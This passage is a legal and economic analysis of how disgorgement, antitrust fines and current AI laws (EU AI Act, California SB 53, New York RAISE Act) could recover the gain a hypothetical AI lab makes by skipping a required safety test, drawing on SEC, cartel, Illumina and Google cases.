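Suppose an executive learns that another company is about to make a takeover offer for her own. She buys 100,000 shares at $20. The offer becomes public the next day and the price settles at $26. Her gain is

100,000 × ($26 − $20) = $600,000

She could have lawfully waited for the announcement and paid $26. A court can therefore use that market price as the counterfactual, without guessing how customers or competitors would have behaved.

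She owes $600,000 regardless of what she does with the shares afterwards. If she sells them a year later at $35, her total profit is $1.5 million, but she made $900,000 of it by taking a risk that any investor could have taken after the announcement. In *SEC v. MacDonald* (1983), an appeals court limited disgorgement to the gain at a reasonable time after the news became public. By the same reasoning, she would still owe $600,000 if the price later fell to $18 and she lost money.

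The calculation is sometimes less simple. If the whole market rose 5 percent that day, about $1 of the $6 increase may have had nothing to do with the offer, which would put her gain closer to $500,000. But an expert can check that against a market index.

In 1984 Congress added a civil penalty for insider trading of up to three times the trader's profit. Together with disgorgement, a trader can owe up to four times the profit, which is enough to offset the expected profit if the authorities catch at least a quarter of violations.

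### When lawful and unlawful profits mix

The investor Alfred Teo hid the true size of his stake in the retailer Musicland and kept buying shares. Best Buy later took over Musicland at a much higher price. Teo argued that his profit came from the takeover, not from his false filings. In 2014 an appeals court upheld an order for him to disgorge more than $17 million, his profit on shares he bought after the violation began. The court found that he had not given enough evidence to separate the two causes. If the SEC had carried that burden of proof, it might have recovered much less.

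In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the Supreme Court discusses an older way to divide a mixed profit, from a 1936 Kentucky case. A man ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land, and a court gave the neighbour a third of the profits. This method is simple, but it doesn't establish what the man would have earned without the trespass. Tourists might have paid almost as much to see only the other two-thirds, or they might not have come at all.

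A court could divide an AI lab's profit by time in the same way. If the hypothetical lab earned its $3.2 billion evenly over two years, four weeks would account for about $123 million. The lab gained more than that, $200 million, because some of the customers who joined early stayed. In the version where those weeks decided who led the market, the lab gained $2 billion, and $123 million is about 6 percent of that.

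The result would also depend on the wording of the testing rule. If the law bans the sale of an untested model, every sale is unlawful, and a regulator could start from the full $3.2 billion and leave the lab to prove that it would have earned $3 billion anyway. If the law only orders the lab to run the test, the sales themselves may be lawful, and the regulator would first have to show which sales came from the head start.

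Shifting the burden of proof works best when the defendant has evidence that the regulator lacks. A lab knows a good deal about why its customers joined. But it probably can't prove that it would have led the market even if it had waited, and the regulator can't prove the opposite. The outcome of a $2 billion dispute could then depend almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof.

### How the Supreme Court and Congress changed the remedy

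When Congress created the SEC in the 1930s, it let the agency ask courts only to forbid future violations. Starting in the 1970s, the SEC persuaded judges to order disgorgement as well, although no statute mentioned it. According to the Supreme Court, the agency later sent much of the money to the Treasury instead of to investors, and the orders often exceeded the defendant's gains.

In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that disgorgement counts as a penalty, so a five-year time limit applied. Charles Kokesh, an investment adviser, had misappropriated $34.9 million from funds he managed. The limit barred the SEC from recovering $29.9 million of that, or 86 percent. A time limit like this most benefits violators whose conduct is hardest to detect.

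In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could take only net profits and must generally return the money to the victims. Charles Liu and his wife had raised about $27 million from Chinese investors for a cancer-treatment centre and spent most of it on marketing and salaries. The lower courts had ordered them to give back nearly everything they had raised. Under the ruling, courts must deduct legitimate expenses, but not spending that merely kept the fraud going.

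The amount an AI lab would hand over depends heavily on which expenses it can deduct. Suppose four weeks of early sales bring in $100 million and running the model for those customers costs $30 million, for a net profit of $70 million. If the lab could also deduct $50 million as a share of the model's training cost, it would hand over only $20 million. It would keep the other $50 million of its gain, because it would have trained the model anyway. A testing law could prevent this by defining net profit as extra sales minus extra costs. That definition would also matter for a lab that makes no profit overall.

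In 2021, soon after *Liu*, Congress amended the statute to list disgorgement among the SEC's powers for the first time. The amendment gave the SEC five years to seek disgorgement, or ten for deliberate fraud, and described the sum as the "unjust enrichment" that a person received as a result of the violation.

The SEC asked for more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch's penny-stock schemes, in which he and others bought shares in tiny companies, promoted them until the price rose, and sold. The case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously on June 4, 2026, that the SEC need not show that investors lost money to obtain disgorgement. The ruling rests on the difference between disgorgement, which takes the defendant's gain, and damages, which courts measure by the victim's loss. When a defendant has profited without leaving anyone poorer, a court must either take the gain or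 let him keep it, and the Supreme Court said that courts have traditionally taken it.

The SEC argues that the 2021 law again lets it keep disgorged money for the government, but the ruling left that question open. The agency conceded that it may take only net profits causally connected to the violation. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues point out in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* that the Court did not examine whether Congress had removed the net-profits limit.

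### Whether a jury must decide the sum

A judge currently decides how much a defendant must disgorge. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion in *Sripetch* that the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution requires a jury. The amendment preserves jury trials for the kinds of claim that common-law courts used to hear, such as claims for damages. It doesn't cover equitable remedies, which judges developed for cases where ordinary legal remedies were inadequate.

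Thomas gave three main reasons for treating SEC disgorgement as an ordinary legal claim. First, the SEC asks for a sum of money and does not trace particular property that belongs to a victim. Second, in 2021 Congress listed disgorgement separately from equitable relief and set separate time limits for it. Third, the SEC keeps so much of the money that disgorgement works like a fine. The agency replied that taking away ill-gotten gains is not a penalty, so defendants have no right to a jury. Thomas answered that juries decide claims for ordinary damages, even though those damages are not a penalty either.

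Appeals courts already disagree on whether defendants have a right to a jury in SEC disgorgement cases. In *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) expect the issue to return to the Supreme Court and think such a right could significantly affect the SEC's enforcement.

A fine larger than the gain is more likely than disgorgement to require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants accused of fraud are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties, because those penalties are meant to punish or deter. A federal fine that multiplied an AI lab's gain to account for undetected violations would have the same purpose. It might still not require a jury, because *Jarkesy* distinguished, but did not overrule, a 1977 decision that let an agency fine employers for workplace-safety violations without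 a jury. A testing rule looks more like a workplace-safety rule than a ban on fraud. The Seventh Amendment right to a jury doesn't apply in state courts, though many states have their own.

A jury could still reach a sensible figure, but it would have to choose between experts who disagree about what customers would have done. The cost and risk of a trial could also push a regulator to settle for less.

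### What the SEC orders and what it collects

The SEC's annual totals show what it has persuaded courts to order, or defendants to accept, rather than what it has received. The figures below come from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance for 2021 to 2025 and from the SEC (2026) for the year to September 2026:

| Fiscal year | Disgorgement and interest ordered | Civil penalties ordered |
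|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.40 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 2022 | $2.25 billion | $4.19 billion |
| 2023 | $3.37 billion | $1.58 billion |
| 2024 | $6.09 billion | $2.10 billion |
| 2025 | $10.76 billion | $7.21 billion |
| 2026 | $0.75 billion | $0.34 billion |

Each of the two largest totals comes mostly from one case. According to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), the judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, a case the SEC brought in 2009, made up $14.9 billion of the $17.9 billion in disgorgement and penalties for 2025. Excluding that judgment and sums the agency counted as satisfied through other proceedings, disgorgement for the year was $1.4 billion. In 2024, a settlement with Terraform Labs, a collapsed cryptocurrency company, accounted for about $4.5 billion of the $8.2 billion total. Terraform was bankrupt, so the SEC was unlikely to recover most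 of that money.

Even the much smaller total for 2026 overstates what defendants still had to pay the SEC. The SEC reported that $235 million of the $752 million in disgorgement and interest counted as satisfied because of a court order in a separate case, which leaves $517 million.

The amount of disgorgement the SEC collects is much harder to find. When the justices asked about the $6.1 billion it had won in 2024, the agency said it had collected less but could not say how much. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) reports that the SEC collected $4.8 billion in "penalties" in fiscal 2025. It does not specify whether this includes disgorgement, and some of the money may have come from orders in earlier years.

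Investors receive even less. The SEC returned $345 million to them in 2024, $262 million in 2025 and $731 million in 2026. Thomas compared the $345 million with the $6.1 billion in orders that year, a ratio of less than 6 percent. This comparison exaggerates how much the government keeps, because the SEC can't distribute money it never collected and often takes years to distribute the rest. The agency told the Court that it designates for distribution 88 percent of the disgorgement it collects, but admitted that investors might not receive all of it.

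Over the six years in the table, the SEC won $25.6 billion in disgorgement and interest and $16.9 billion in penalties. If the disgorgement equalled the violators' combined gain, they owed about 1.7 times what they gained. That would deter them only if the authorities caught at least 60 percent of violations and collected every dollar. The comparison is rough because many penalties have no matching gain. For example, the SEC (2026) counted $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022 for failures to keep records of staff messages. The totals also leave out criminal fines and prison.

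Penalties would be easier to collect from a frontier lab than from a failed Ponzi scheme, because the lab would usually still be in business with customers and investors. But the sums would be large by the SEC's standards. The middle estimate for the value of a month's lead in AI was $360 million, and offsetting that would require a penalty of $1.44 billion at a 25 percent detection probability. That is nearly twice the disgorgement and interest the SEC won from all its defendants in 2026.

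### Evidence that traders respond

Research on insider trading suggests that profit-based penalties change behaviour. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) uses data from 530 SEC investigations and two events that changed the penalties traders could expect. When legal risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively and concentrated on more valuable tips. A lab facing a larger fine might likewise stop skipping safety tests on minor updates but still skip one on a model that could put it ahead of its rivals.

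Enforcing a law may matter more than passing it. In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Bhattacharya and Daouk found that 87 of 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. The return that investors demanded for holding shares fell after a country's first prosecution, but not after it passed a law. This evidence is indirect, since investors may demand lower returns for other reasons.

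Neither study isolates the effect of disgorgement, because insider traders also risk fines, prison and the end of their careers. They also act alone or in small groups, while a company's decision to skip a test may involve dozens of people, few of whom would personally lose the money the company disgorges.

### What a skipped test shares with securities fraud

A skipped safety test shares several features that make disgorgement manageable in securities cases. The law can set a precise deadline or testing period, as it did for First City's disclosure. The violator keeps detailed records of what it sold and when. After *Sripetch*, the SEC can obtain disgorgement even without a measurable loss, and a legislature could write the same rule into an AI law.

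The main thing missing in an AI case is a market price that shows what would have happened otherwise, because nobody trades the right to release a model four weeks early. An insider trader's shares, by contrast, were identical before and after the announcement, and thousands of other people were trading them.

If the leading labs become listed companies, their share prices could help a court estimate what a safety delay costs them. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion announces that it will delay a release by four weeks to finish a required test, and its shares fall 0.1 percent more than the market. That would put the cost of the delay at about $1 billion, including any effect on the lab's chance of a lasting lead, which sales records can't measure. But the fall might also reflect a fear that the test had found something wrong. Ordinary price movements could easily hide a 0.1 percent change, so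 a court would need many such announcements to get a useful figure.

Securities law could also apply directly if a listed lab lied to investors about its testing. If the lab sold $10 billion of new shares at a price the lie had raised by 2 percent, its gain would be about $200 million, and the SEC could seek that sum without any AI law. But a lab that skipped a test and made no misleading statement about it might owe nothing. Even if the lab had lied, the SEC would be recovering its gain from the share sale, not its profit from early customers.

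A skipped test also has no obvious victim. Campbell and colleagues note that the Court did not decide in *Sripetch* whether the SEC can seek disgorgement for technical violations that don't affect investors' legal interests, and they think the agency itself almost certainly can't count as the victim.

The closest thing to a victim may be a rival that lost customers while it ran its own tests. A legislature could give such rivals a right to the disgorged money. In the two-lab game, paying the rival this way lowered the detection probability needed for compliance. With several rivals, a court would have to decide how many customers each had lost, so dividing the money could be as hard as calculating the violator's gain.

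## What antitrust fines take from firms that broke the rules

In an AI case, there would be no market price from which to work out what a lab would have earned by waiting. Antitrust authorities face a similar problem. When companies in a cartel secretly agree to keep prices high, nobody can observe what customers would have paid under competition. Most authorities therefore start their fine calculations from the cartel's sales, which are already in the companies' accounts, instead of estimating the gain.

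### Sales as a stand-in for the gain

The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they set criminal fines, set the starting point for a cartel's fine at 20 percent of the affected sales. They assume that an average cartel gains about 10 percent of the selling price and that its customers lose more than that. Using a fixed percentage spares courts the time and expense of calculating the actual gain or loss.

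Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, argue that basing fines on revenue instead of the firm's gain saves courts no work in the United States. The maximum fine there is $100 million, twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greatest, so courts have to calculate the gain anyway. That is true only of the largest fines, because a court that stays below $100 million doesn't need to know the gain.

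Companies can dispute sales figures too. In 2011 a British tribunal substantially cut the fines on a cartel of construction recruiters because the competition authority had used the wrong measure of affected sales.

### The European Commission's formula

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, adopted its current fining guidelines in 2006. In its report on that year, the European Commission said it wanted fines to deter more, and that it would base them on a percentage of yearly sales of the product concerned. The starting amount for a cartel member is

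F = S × (a × t + b)

- S is the company's yearly sales of the affected product in Europe, normally in the last full year of the violation.
- a is a share of up to 30 percent, which depends on how serious the violation was.
- t is the number of years it lasted.
- b is an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 percent, which a cartel member owes however short the cartel was.

The Commission counts sales before value-added tax, rounds its figures, and may give companies with similar sales the same starting amount, according to Competition Policy International (2021). It then raises or lowers that amount for aggravating or mitigating circumstances. The final fine can't exceed 10 percent of the company's total worldwide turnover in the previous year.

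The guidelines put cartels at the higher end of the scale, but the Commission has usually chosen shares of about 15 to 20 percent. Suppose a company sells €100 million of a product each year and belongs to a cartel for five years. If the Commission uses 16 percent of annual sales for both the yearly charge and the entry fee, the fine is €80 million for the five years plus a €16 million entry fee, or €96 million. If the company's total turnover is only €600 million, the cap of 10 percent of turnover reduces the fine to €60 million.

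The guidelines also let the Commission raise a fine above the firm's gain where it can estimate that gain. The Commission rarely uses this power, which requires the calculation that the formula was meant to avoid and is still subject to the 10 percent cap. Gentile, Reims and Petrov write in *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* that the Commission has "a wide discretion" within the cap. The EU's General Court can then raise or lower the fine (Skadden, *Fining policy and principles*, 2015).

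The revision now under way covers Regulation 1/2003, the law behind the guidelines, but not the guidelines themselves. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to agree on it from 2027.

The formula would produce a large fine for a skipped safety test, even if the violation was short. The guidelines count anything under six months as half a year. If all of the hypothetical lab's $5 billion in annual sales came from the untested model, a rate of 16 percent would give $400 million for the half-year plus an entry fee of $800 million. The cap would cut that $1.2 billion total to $500 million. This is two and a half times the lab's $200 million gain, so it would deter the lab if the chance of detection was at least 40 percent. If the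 head start was worth $2 billion, the same fine would take back only a quarter of it.

A head start could be worth the most in a lab's own research. But a lab that used the untested model only for that research would have no affected sales, so the formula would give zero.

The cap can also differ for the same offence. Bageri and colleagues object that it is higher for a company active in many markets than for a specialist. If a rival lab belonged to a technology group with $300 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $30 billion, 60 times the independent lab's.

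Legislatures cap fines partly to avoid bankrupting companies. Bageri and colleagues doubt that this is a good reason. A bankrupt company can continue under new owners, who may be less likely to collude. Protecting companies from bankruptcy may also encourage them to take on more debt so that they can't pay a large fine.

### Whether cartel fines exceed the gain

A cartel's gain depends mainly on its overcharge, the amount by which it raises prices above the competitive level. John Connor's 2014 survey of several hundred cartels found a median overcharge of 23 percent. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni (2015) argued that such surveys contain biased estimates and, after correcting for the bias, put the median at about 16 percent.

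In the €100 million example, a 16 percent overcharge means about €13.8 million of each year's sales is extra profit, or €69 million over five years. At 23 percent, the total is about €93 million. (Both figures ignore the customers a cartel loses by charging more.) The €96 million fine is larger than either gain, so a company that was certain to be caught would lose money. With the fine capped at €60 million, it would still profit.

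A cartel may never be caught. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) estimated that US authorities had a 13 to 17 percent chance of catching a cartel in any given year. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal (2008) put the figure at about 13 percent for the EU. Both studies used only cartels that the authorities eventually found, so the true rates are probably lower. Peter Ormosi (2014) compared cartels discovered in different ways, much as the EPA panel suggested for pollution, and concluded that the EU catches fewer than a fifth of cartels.

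Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from such evidence about whether fines are high enough. Connor and Robert Lande (2012) found that US penalties, including prison and private damages, were only 9 to 21 percent as large as they should be. Combe and Monnier (2011) thought that European fines were also too low, and called the opposite view "the myth of overenforcement". Marie-Laure Allain, Boyer and Jean-Pierre Ponssard (2011) replied in a paper on "the myth of underdeterrence" that many European fines were already high enough. A 2010 legal review, *The 2006 Guidelines on Fines*, found the fines "by no means excessive", though it mainly examined how the Commission applied its method.

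Much of the disagreement over European fines comes from whether the 13 percent is treated as a company's chance of ever being caught or its chance of being caught each year. If it is the chance of ever being caught, deterring the company in the example takes a fine of €69 million divided by 0.13, or about €530 million. If it is the yearly chance, and leaving the cartel ends the risk, the company can decide each year whether to stay. One more year earns it €13.8 million, so a fine of €13.8 million divided by 0.13, or about €106 million, is enough to make it leave. The actual fine of €96 million is about 18 percent of the first figure and 90 percent of the second.

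Even on the yearly view, the formula does less to stop a cartel from starting. After one year the fine would be €32 million. With a 13 percent chance of paying it, the company would lose about €4 million on average, much less than the €13.8 million it gains.

Skipping a safety test is more like taking a single gamble than like joining a cartel, which a firm can later leave. Once a lab has released the model, obeying the rule next time doesn't remove the risk that the skipped test will be discovered. If a regulator had only a 13 percent chance of ever catching the lab, the fine would need to be almost eight times the gain to offset it.

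### How fines on revenue change prices

A fine based on sales can also make an undeterred cartel behave worse. Bageri and colleagues show this with a cartel that expects to lose a share φ of its revenue if the authorities catch it. With detection probability q, the fine works like a tax of qφ on every sale. The cartel keeps only (1 − qφ) of its revenue but still pays all its production costs, so it sells until its marginal revenue, the revenue from one more unit, equals

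c / (1 − qφ)

where c is the cost of making a unit. Without the fine, it would sell until marginal revenue equalled c. The fine therefore makes the cartel sell less and charge more than an ordinary monopolist.

In their numerical example, each unit costs 30 to make, and the number sold is 100 minus the price. A monopolist would charge 65 and sell 35 units. If q is 40 percent and φ is 30 percent, the expected tax on revenue is 12 percent, and the cartel charges about 67 and sells about 33 units. The higher price reduces its profit before fines by about 4.2 but its expected fines by about 7.9. Consumers' benefit, the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, is 11 percent lower than at the monopolist's price. A fine on profit would leave the price at 65, because the price that maximises profit also maximises any fixed share of it.

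Bageri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes well-informed managers who plan for the fine. Higher fines also deter some cartels, which removes the distortion in those markets. The damage is greatest when the fine is large enough to affect the price but too small to prevent the cartel.

Fines on revenue also fall much harder on companies with thin profit margins. Bageri and colleagues found that, among companies the EU had punished, revenue was 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass and 117.4 times profit at Panasonic. A fine of 20 percent of revenue would equal about 1.2 times the first company's profit and 23 times the second's. These profits include ordinary earnings as well as any gain from a cartel, so the ratios only indicate how large the difference could be.

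Yannis Katsoulacos, Evgenia Motchenkova and David Ulph (2015) proposed basing cartel fines on the overcharge, and compared this with fines on revenue, fines on profit and fixed fines. Cartels that still formed charged the lowest prices under overcharge-based fines and the highest under revenue-based ones. Overcharge-based fines were also best for consumers when deterrence was included.

The same numerical example shows why. A competitive market would charge 30 and sell 70 units. Suppose the fine is the overcharge per unit multiplied by those 70 units, and the cartel expects to pay a fifth of it on average. Raising the price by 1 then adds 14 to the expected fine, so the cartel's most profitable price falls from 65 to 58.

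An AI lab's equivalent of the overcharge is the length of its head start. If the fine rose with each day gained, a lab determined to release early would still have a reason to shorten its head start, perhaps by running part of the test. A fine on the model's revenue would instead encourage the lab to sell less of the model, which would not make the model safer. But a per-day fine could still be far too small if the first few days decided who led the market.

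### Attempts to take the gain directly

The FTC won one of the largest antitrust disgorgements in a case against Cephalon, which sold the sleep-disorder drug Provigil. In 2005 and 2006, Cephalon settled patent disputes with four makers of generic drugs, paying them more than $300 million in total, and they agreed to keep their cheaper versions off the market until 2012. Cephalon's chief executive said the deals had brought "$4 billion in sales that no one expected".

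The FTC sued Cephalon in 2008. In 2015 Teva, which had bought Cephalon, agreed to pay $1.2 billion, mostly to compensate wholesalers, pharmacies and insurers that had overpaid. The payment was 30 percent of the extra sales the chief executive had described, although part of that revenue would have covered costs. The FTC could estimate Cephalon's gain because generic drugs usually lower prices predictably.

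In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a law letting the FTC ask courts for injunctions did not also let it recover money. The FTC had used that law to win a $1.27 billion order against a payday-lending business. It can still recover money for some consumer frauds through another procedure, but that procedure doesn't cover antitrust violations. An AI testing law would therefore need to expressly authorize disgorgement, as Congress did for the SEC in 2021.

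Courts can sometimes order disgorgement under state law instead. The FTC and seven states sued Martin Shkreli, whose company had raised the price of the drug Daraprim from $17.50 to $750 a pill and blocked generic competition. In 2022 a judge ordered Shkreli to disgorge $64.6 million under the states' laws, which *AMG* did not affect.

Germany has tried to make the gain easier to prove. Its competition authority had long been able to confiscate the profit from an antitrust violation but had hardly ever done so, because the profit was too difficult to calculate. Since November 2023, the law has presumed that a violator gained at least 1 percent of its domestic sales of the products concerned. The authority can claim more if it can justify a higher estimate, up to 10 percent of the company's total turnover.

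To rebut the presumption, a company has to show that it made no profit of that size during the period, even counting its whole corporate group. Showing that the violation earned it less isn't enough. The presumption would hold for a profitable technology company, but a lab that loses money while building a lead could escape it by producing its accounts. The amount would also be small. If the hypothetical lab made all its sales in Germany, 1 percent of four weeks' sales would be about $3.8 million, compared with a gain of $200 million.

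China's Anti-Monopoly Law requires the authorities to confiscate a firm's illegal gain and also fine it 1 to 10 percent of its previous year's sales. In practice, they have often imposed only the fine. They did so in two of their best-known cases, fining Qualcomm about 6.1 billion yuan in 2015 and Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021.

Chinese regulators have confiscated gains when the amounts were easier to calculate. In 2020 the market regulator punished Kanghui, a distributor that had gained control of the supply of an ingredient for calcium injections and greatly raised the ingredient's price. It confiscated about 109 million yuan and fined the company another 144 million. A distributor's gain is relatively easy to calculate because it buys and resells the same product. Alibaba's gain from stopping merchants from using rival websites was harder to calculate because it depended on where those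 merchants and their customers would otherwise have gone. An AI lab's gain from early customers is hard to calculate for the same reason.

### Illumina's early purchase of Grail

Completing a merger before the authorities approve it, known as gun-jumping, closely resembles skipping a safety test. Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, agreed to buy Grail, the developer of a blood test for early signs of cancer, for $8 billion. The deal had to close by the end of 2021, and MedCity News reported that Illumina would have owed $300 million if it didn't. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, while the European Commission was still investigating it.

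In July 2023 the European Commission fined Illumina €432 million (about $476 million), the legal maximum of 10 percent of its revenue. Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023) gives the previous record for gun-jumping as €124.5 million. Grail paid a symbolic €1,000.

The Commission concluded that Illumina had treated the fine as a cost of doing business. In a statement quoted by MedTech Dive, it said Illumina had "strategically weighed up" the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if it failed to complete the deal. It said Illumina had also considered the profit it could make by closing early, "even if it were ultimately forced to divest GRAIL". According to BioSpace's *EU Hits Illumina with Record $476M Fine for Unapproved Grail Deal*, Illumina called the fine "unlawful, inappropriate, and disproportionate" and said it had closed the deal because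 nothing in the United States prevented it and the deal would otherwise have expired.

The public cap made such a calculation easy. If avoiding the $300 million fee had been the only benefit, closing the deal early would have been worthwhile as long as the chance of a $476 million fine was below 63 percent. Any expected profit from owning Grail would have raised that threshold. A lab with a funding deadline could make the same comparison using the maximum fine in the testing law.

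Illumina's legal position proved strong. The two companies' sales were below the EU's usual thresholds for merger review, and the Commission had taken the case at the request of national authorities. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that those authorities could not refer a deal they had no power to review themselves. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine, even though Illumina had publicly announced the early closing. The first labs to face a new AI testing law would have similar grounds to hope that a court would reject the regulator's authority.

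Illumina still lost heavily on the purchase. In October 2023 the Commission ordered it to sell Grail, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The European Commission prohibits and plans to unwind Illumina's acquisition of Grail* describes, and US authorities also opposed the deal. When Illumina separated from Grail in June 2024, Grail's market value was a small fraction of $8 billion. A penalty based on the realised gain would have been zero, even though the Commission believed that Illumina had closed the deal early partly for profit.

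### Google's lead in search

The US case against Google tested whether a court can reverse a lead a company has already won. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in internet search and search advertising. In 2021 Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to make it the exclusive default search engine, under contracts that covered about half of all US searches.

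Google's lead compounded in much the way a lead in AI might. More searches gave it more data about what users wanted, which improved its results and attracted more users and advertising money. Google then spent some of that money on the next set of exclusive contracts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), Google trained part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

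In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta identified three "fruits" of the violation that Google should lose: freedom from competition, the scale of its data, and revenue. Google argued that he first had to calculate how much of its scale and revenue came from the illegal contracts, but Mehta found no precedent for that. He reasoned that if a benefit counted only when it came entirely or mainly from the violation, a monopolist could keep the benefit by pointing to some lawful reason for its success.

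He could do without the calculation because his order took no money. It changed how Google competes:

- Google may not make exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI assistants. It may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year.
- It must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, along with some of the data it collects from users.
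- It must supply those competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years. In the first year they can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of their queries, and the limit then falls.

The judgment lasts six years. AI companies such as OpenAI can count as competitors under it, because Judge Mehta wanted to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI products.

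Mehta still required evidence of cause and effect, and more of it for harsher remedies. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly but were not the only reason for it. On that evidence, he ordered Google to share data but did not force it to sell Chrome. A court could apply the same standard to an AI lab when nobody can calculate the value of its head start.

He also refused to ban payments for default status, although he accepted that a ban could stimulate competition. He feared that losing the money would badly hurt the browser developers and phone makers that depend on it. Google's advertising revenue had grown from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021, and the judgment left it free to spend that money on future contracts. State officials complained that Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive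 conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported.

Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks that Judge Mehta mostly fitted the remedy to the violation and was right not to break up Google. But eight economists, lawyers and technologists told the appeals court that the remedy falls short because the payments continue, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*.

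Forcing a firm to share its lead would be riskier in AI than in search. If a lab had skipped a safety test, ordering it to give its model to competitors would spread any danger the test was meant to find. A court could more safely order the lab to share computing power or release customers from long contracts, which would help its rivals without giving them the model.

Both sides have appealed. Google challenges both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. Mulholland (2026) says in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". The government wants the appeals court to reconsider the payment ban but has not appealed over Chrome. They jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

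The data sharing had not begun by May 2026, more than five and a half years after the government sued, whereas many AI customers move to newer models within months. Mehta refused that month to suspend the sharing during the appeal, partly because it was still months away, MLex (2026) reported. He let Google ask again once a competitor was about to receive the data.

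## What current AI laws could take from a frontier lab

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's limit for a cartel member is 10 percent. For a large lab, a 3 percent fine would still be far more than the fixed penalties in American state laws. None of these AI laws ties the penalty to what the lab gained.

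### Europe's 3 percent cap

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but it doesn't specify how long the evaluation must last. The 20 business days come from the voluntary Code of Practice, so a lab that gives outside testers one week hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the testing was inadequate, which would be much easier if the lab had done no testing.

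The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine for developers that break the rules "intentionally or negligently", of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 percent of it.

The same ceiling applies to a developer that gives the Commission false or incomplete information, refuses it access to a model, or ignores a request to withdraw one. A lab that faked an evaluation and sent the results to the Commission in response to a formal request could therefore be fined on two grounds. The article doesn't specify whether each ground could cost the full 3 percent. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up for as long as a company disobeys, but sets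 no rate.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the lab made, including under the code. The lab's gain is not on that list. But national authorities, which enforce many of the Act's rules on AI systems such as hiring tools, can consider "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided" when they set fines under Article 99.

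The omission probably doesn't stop the Commission from considering what a lab gained. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a fine smaller than the profit from the violation would do little to dissuade a lab. But a lab could point to Article 99 and argue that legislators left gain out of Article 101 on purpose. The EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase these fines, would have to decide. Even if the Commission won, it could use the gain only to set a fine below the cap.

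### Fixed sums in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require any particular test, so a lab that skips an evaluation violates it only if the lab committed to that evaluation in its framework. This also gives labs some reason to keep their commitments vague. Faking an evaluation is legally riskier, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

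How much California could collect depends on what counts as one violation, which the law doesn't define precisely. If the hypothetical lab committed a single violation by skipping its evaluation, it would pay at most $1 million for a gain of $200 million. If each of the 28 days of its head start counted, the maximum would be $28 million. The penalty could exceed the gain only if violations kept accruing daily for as long as the untested model was on sale. A court might well reject that reading, but under it two years of violations would come to $730 million, enough to offset the gain if the detection probability were at least 27 percent.

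California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns how the company developed and tested its models. Any SB 53 penalty in that case would be capped at the same $1 million per violation, so the state would need other laws to get a large penalty.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. As amended, it allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the legislature originally passed. The original text also let the attorney general ask a court to block a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Observers expected the amendments to remove or narrow that power. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so a lab would face no fine under it for skipping a test before then.

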